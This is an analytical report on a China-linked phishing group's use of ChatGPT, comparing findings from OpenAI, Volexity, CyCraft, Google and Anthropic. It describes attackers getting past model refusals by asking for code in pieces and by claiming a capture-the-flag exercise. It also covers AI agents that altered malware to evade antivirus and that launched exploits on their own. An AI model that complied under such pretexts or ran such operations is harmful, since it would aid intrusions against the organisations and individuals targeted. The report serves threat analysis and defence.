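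Volexity had seen the same sender address in its own investigation. Proofpoint had recorded a very similar one, also in the name of Amelia Chavez, that was used to deliver malware in April 2025. Because both the address and the malware match, the group behind the bank emails almost certainly targeted Uyghurs and Tibetans too. If Citizen Lab identified the variant correctly, the group was still sending HealthKick after newer versions had appeared.

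### GLITTER CARP, SEQUIN CARP and UTA0388

GLITTER CARP and SEQUIN CARP, the two groups that Brown and colleagues named, are probably both distinct from UTA0388, though the study is inconsistent about GLITTER CARP. GLITTER CARP steals passwords through fake Google login pages. SEQUIN CARP targets journalists and tries to persuade them to give an app access to their email, which can let the attackers in without a password.

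The HealthKick emails appear in the chapter on GLITTER CARP, and the list of technical indicators puts both Amelia Chavez addresses under that name. According to one passage, Volexity had observed "the same actor" that Citizen Lab calls GLITTER CARP. A reader who relied on these parts would conclude that GLITTER CARP and UTA0388 are the same group.

But where Brown and colleagues discuss the relationship directly, they attribute the HealthKick emails to "a separate group (UNK_DropPitch)". They match GLITTER CARP to UNK_SparkyCarp, which Proofpoint also treats as distinct from UNK_DropPitch. They also say that GLITTER CARP probably focuses only on getting into email accounts, which would be an odd description of a group that also installed backdoors. The direct discussion is therefore more reliable than the indicator list, which probably reflects that both kinds of email reached the same people.

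Brown and colleagues concluded from that overlap that the two groups were most likely coordinating in some way. They could not tell whether the arrangement was formal or informal, or whether one client had given both groups the same targets. They say Proofpoint also saw both groups target the same organizations. In Proofpoint's published report, however, UNK_SparkyCarp targeted a chip company and UNK_DropPitch targeted banks, so the public evidence for coordination comes mainly from the Uyghur and Tibetan cases.

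SEQUIN CARP has no comparable connection to UTA0388. Brown and colleagues match it to TAOTH, a campaign that the security firm Trend Micro described, because SEQUIN CARP and TAOTH shared servers and used the same Chinese notification service.

The study's attribution section, which concerns GLITTER CARP and SEQUIN CARP, concludes with high confidence that both are affiliated with the Chinese government and with medium confidence that commercial contractors may have been behind them. The argument for contractors in GLITTER CARP's case is that a government unit would be unlikely to pursue both diaspora activists and the chip industry. A similar argument could apply to UTA0388, which wrote to bank analysts, American academics and Uyghur organizations, but Brown and colleagues do not make it.

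The reports quote no Chinese response to the findings about HealthKick or UTA0388, only responses to earlier accusations. In April 2025, after the ICIJ published an investigation into China's pursuit of critics abroad, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China opposed "groundless accusation, vilification and smears" against its normal law enforcement and judicial cooperation.

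## How much ChatGPT helped the attackers

OpenAI, Volexity and CyCraft all believe UTA0388, or people working closely with it, used a language model for phishing, and none claims that the group invented a new kind of attack. They disagree about how much of the work people were still doing, and about whether speed is a danger when the methods are old.

### What each company argues

Only OpenAI has the attackers' conversations with ChatGPT. Its investigators saw ChatGPT refuse plainly malicious requests and answer others with material that matched well-documented public techniques. Michael Flossman, who leads OpenAI's threat intelligence engineering team, told reporters that every case had involved "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities", according to WPTV's *‘Evolution, not revolution’*. In the Chinese-language case, OpenAI thought the likely gains were fewer language errors,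 faster routine coding and quicker adjustments when something failed. Ben Nimmo, the company's principal investigator, called this evolution rather than revolution, but added that in AI "evolution moves fast".

Volexity studied the emails and files that reached targets between June and August 2025. Infosecurity Magazine reported that some messages combined English, Mandarin and German, and that the malware archives also contained pornographic videos, nonsensical text and Buddhist chants. Volexity said that no single item proved the attackers had used a language model, but that the evidence as a whole strongly supported that conclusion.

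Its medium-confidence judgment that some emails went out with little or no human oversight is separate and more cautious. The Hacker News quoted it as referring to automation, "LLM or otherwise", which could include an ordinary script that fills in and sends a template.

CyCraft dropped the qualification and wrote of "LLM-driven automated attacks". It also argued that the rapid changes to GOVERSHELL, the switch from C++ to Go, and the group's tendency to rewrite code rather than build on it suggest that a model wrote some of the malware. A TecnetOne blog post about Volexity's findings draws much the same inference from the rewriting, so the idea may have started with Volexity.

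The quick rewriting, with five versions in five months, is weak evidence that a model helped, because the programs were small and malware developers have good reason to replace code that security products can detect. The operators' requests to ChatGPT for Go programs resembling GOVERSHELL are better evidence, though OpenAI does not say that any finished malware came from its model.

CyCraft sells tools for testing and protecting AI systems, so it benefits if customers worry about attacks that use AI. OpenAI has the opposite interest because it sells the model. These interests don't make either company wrong, and they are a poor guide to what a company will conclude. Anthropic also sells a model, Claude, but has reached much more alarming conclusions about how attackers use it.

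### Speed without novelty

A group could get far more work done with a model that gave it no novel capability in OpenAI's sense.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model cuts the time someone needs to write a convincing phishing email in a foreign language from 30 minutes to five. In a 40-hour week, that person could write 480 emails instead of 80. The emails would not be of a new kind, so OpenAI could correctly report no novel capability, even though six times as many people might receive a phishing email.

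Sending six times as many emails would not necessarily produce more victims. The group would gain nothing if recipients were only a sixth as likely to fall for each one. It might also run out of suitable targets, since a limited number of bank analysts cover Taiwanese chip companies. Phishing that relies on building rapport also requires a person or program to answer replies.

The published accounts of the three cases do not include the figures needed to measure how much ChatGPT helped the attackers, such as how many recipients opened the malware. Volexity said it had too little data to judge whether UTA0388's use of language models had succeeded. But it expected the volume of tailored emails to create a significant number of opportunities, even though some of the emails were in the wrong language.

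Volexity counted 26 emails in the group's busiest three days. If each took 30 minutes to write, a figure assumed here for illustration, that would be 13 hours of work, which one person could manage without a model. It is harder to explain how one person could have written in so many languages without a model, although translation software would have helped.

In one case from OpenAI's February 2026 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, some AI-generated social media posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI thought the popularity of the accounts that posted them mattered more than the use of AI. So producing more material does not guarantee a larger audience.

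In the other, a network probably based in Cambodia ran a fake dating agency, using an automated chatbot alongside staff who prompted ChatGPT by hand. OpenAI judged that it was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month, but based this estimate mainly on the scammers' own messages. Romance scams are much older than language models, so if the estimate is right, the operation did a great deal of harm without a new technique.

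OpenAI's test compares the model's answers with everything publicly available, so it can miss a large change in what one particular group can do. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a suspected Chinese attacker that used Gemini, Google's model, for help with cloud systems it did not know well. Information about such systems is public, and Google treated the case as a gain in productivity. But the attacker could now work on systems that it might otherwise have left alone.

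Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses a different standard, uplift, which is how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have caused without it, judged by the speed, scale and depth of the operation. Uplift is closer to what potential victims would want to know, but it is harder to measure because nobody can watch the same attackers run the same operation without the model.

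### How much of the phishing was automatic

The evidence about automation looks contradictory at first, but Proofpoint, Volexity and OpenAI were looking at different stages of the attack.

| Source | Stage of the attack | When | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofpoint | After the malware was running | A campaign in late May 2025 | People typed the commands |
| Volexity | Emails and files as targets received them | June to August 2025 | Software generated and sent some emails with little checking |
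| OpenAI | Drafting and coding in ChatGPT | Not stated | People edited drafts and explored automation |

All of these can be true. An operator could polish an email in ChatGPT, give it to a script that adapted it and sent it to a list of addresses, and resume manual work only when an infected computer made contact. The group may also have automated more of its work over the summer, after the campaign that Proofpoint watched.

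Volexity treated the fabrications in the phishing emails as a sign that the attackers used a language model. It was probably right, although careless people could have made some of the same errors. The fabrications don't show that nobody read the output, because the operators OpenAI watched edited their drafts closely and still left in the implausible contact details.

Mixed languages are better evidence than bad German that nobody checked the emails, because a Chinese-speaking operator might overlook mistakes in German but would probably notice Mandarin in the middle of an English email. However, a simple script could also insert the wrong block of text without any help from a model.

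CyCraft calls the odd files likely remnants of automated generation. That is plausible for the meaningless text, but less so for the pornography and Buddhist chants. Someone may have added those as a joke or as filler, or a script may have packed up whatever was in a folder.

The group most likely wrote with a language model, used fairly ordinary software to collect addresses and send emails, and did not check the results very carefully. This carelessness is consistent with automation, since a careless operator is more likely to let a script run unchecked. Volexity's medium confidence in that claim seems about right. Nothing published about these emails shows a model choosing targets or running a campaign by itself.

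OpenAI's report does not compare the drafts in the banned accounts with the emails Volexity collected. Such a comparison could settle much of this. If the delivered emails matched drafts that people had edited one at a time, the case that the emails were generated without supervision would be weaker.

### What bans and refusals achieve

Flossman said that OpenAI's safeguards had "worked as intended" because the models refused clearly malicious requests. But those refusals did not stop the Russian-speaking developer from obtaining working code by asking for components.

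Google found that attackers could also get around refusals with a cover story. When Gemini refused to help a China-linked attacker find weaknesses in a compromised system, the attacker claimed to be in a capture-the-flag exercise, a contest in which people practice hacking. Gemini then gave useful help, and the attacker kept using the excuse. Google has since strengthened the model and the filters around it.

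OpenAI handles gray-zone requests with its second check, which looks for patterns across an account's history and avoids disrupting ordinary users. This approach is reasonable, but some attackers will get help before investigators find them.

A group banned from ChatGPT can switch to other tools. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT and that the wider effort used locally run AI models, especially Chinese ones.

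Attackers can also use other people's accounts. Anthropic found that criminals had stolen a victim's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks, partly to attack other organizations. Banning all the criminals' own accounts would not have stopped this.

Bans still hinder attackers somewhat, since they lose their accounts and OpenAI's partners may improve their defenses when OpenAI shares what it has learned. The investigations can be more valuable than the bans. In one of Google's cases, an Iranian group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's C2 server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the group's campaign. Attackers who run a model on their own computers don't reveal such details to an AI company.

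It is not clear how much the bans reported in October 2025 slowed the operators down, because OpenAI does not say when it banned them or what they did afterwards.

OpenAI is also judging its own product, and it has an interest in finding that its model added little. Volexity and CyCraft mostly worked from emails and malware, so their findings do not directly test OpenAI's verdict on novelty. But outside researchers found fairly simple malware and familiar delivery methods, which gives the verdict some support and fits OpenAI's description of a competent but unsophisticated group.

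Nimmo told reporters that when attackers use several models, investigators get "just a glimpse" of how they are using any one of them, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). OpenAI's conclusions do not always reflect this limit. In the Russian-language and Korean-language cases, OpenAI wrote that it had found "no evidence" of novel capabilities, which is a fair claim to make from a partial view. In the Chinese-language case, it also stated flatly that its model "did not introduce novel offensive capabilities". To be sure of that, OpenAI would need to know what the operators built with the model's answers.

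### Whether the verdict still holds

Later research has given little reason to overturn OpenAI's verdict on how much ChatGPT helped the three sets of accounts. But the verdict was already out of date as a description of attackers in general when OpenAI published it.

In June 2025, Google identified malware it calls PROMPTSTEAL, which queried a language model while running. APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, was using it against Ukraine. PROMPTSTEAL got its commands from an openly available Chinese model instead of carrying them in its own code. Google said it had not seen malware do this in a live operation before.

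When Google published these findings on 5 November 2025, it wrote that attackers were no longer using AI "just for productivity gains". Some of its examples were less advanced than that suggests. PROMPTFLUX, which was meant to have Gemini rewrite its code to avoid detection, was still experimental and could not break into a network. PROMPTSTEAL worked and its method was new, but it collected documents and system information, as spies' malware has done for decades.

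Anthropic's case differed more from what OpenAI had described. *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that Anthropic detected an operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, in mid-September 2025, about three weeks before OpenAI's report. UTA0388 had asked ChatGPT for emails and code to use elsewhere, whereas GTG-1002 had AI carry out attacks with considerable autonomy.

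Models also improved quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. These scores don't show how well the models would perform in a real attack, but OpenAI expected the trend to continue and warned that its upcoming models would probably pose a "high" cybersecurity risk.

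By April 2026, OpenAI was describing the threat in much stronger terms, writing in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) that malicious actors were using AI to "scale attacks, lower barriers to entry, and increase sophistication". OpenAI's *Security* page lists two posts from that August, one about "critical cyber capabilities" and another about a narrowing window for defenders.

OpenAI's threat reports have not reflected this change. The February 2026 report covered scams, influence operations and suspected attempts to recruit Americans, but no malware cases. The October 2026 report covered Russian and Iranian influence operations (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

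The Russian-speaking developer in the October 2025 report repeatedly asked ChatGPT for help hiding malware from antivirus programs. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian espionage group, which Anthropic calls GTG-20006, whose AI agents did this kind of work without being asked each time. The agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, modified it until they no longer detected it. Anthropic identified more than 20 organizations that the group had targeted, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

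In another case, suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 corporate customers, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. Anthropic concluded that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between individuals and well-funded state groups. In most of the operations Anthropic described, people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data, while AI did much more than answer questions.

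Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and says they are not typical. Its broader study covered 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reported that 67.3% of those accounts had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware. The figure covers only accounts that Anthropic caught, so it cannot show how many attackers use AI or how much they gain from it.

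Security researchers outside the AI companies have seen similar changes. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, described two criminal groups in Latin America that relied on commercial language models to coordinate their operations. Google, which sells a model but also investigates attacks on other companies' customers, found that criminals and state groups were increasingly using AI to automate and scale their attacks, according to *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026).

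Two months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift from basic prompting to systems of several AI agents working autonomously. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reported that one such system wrote exploits and launched them without human input. The flaws it attacked already had fixes, but some organizations are slow to install them. A skilled person could have attacked the same flaws, so even this system might not count as a novel capability under the test OpenAI applied in October 2025.
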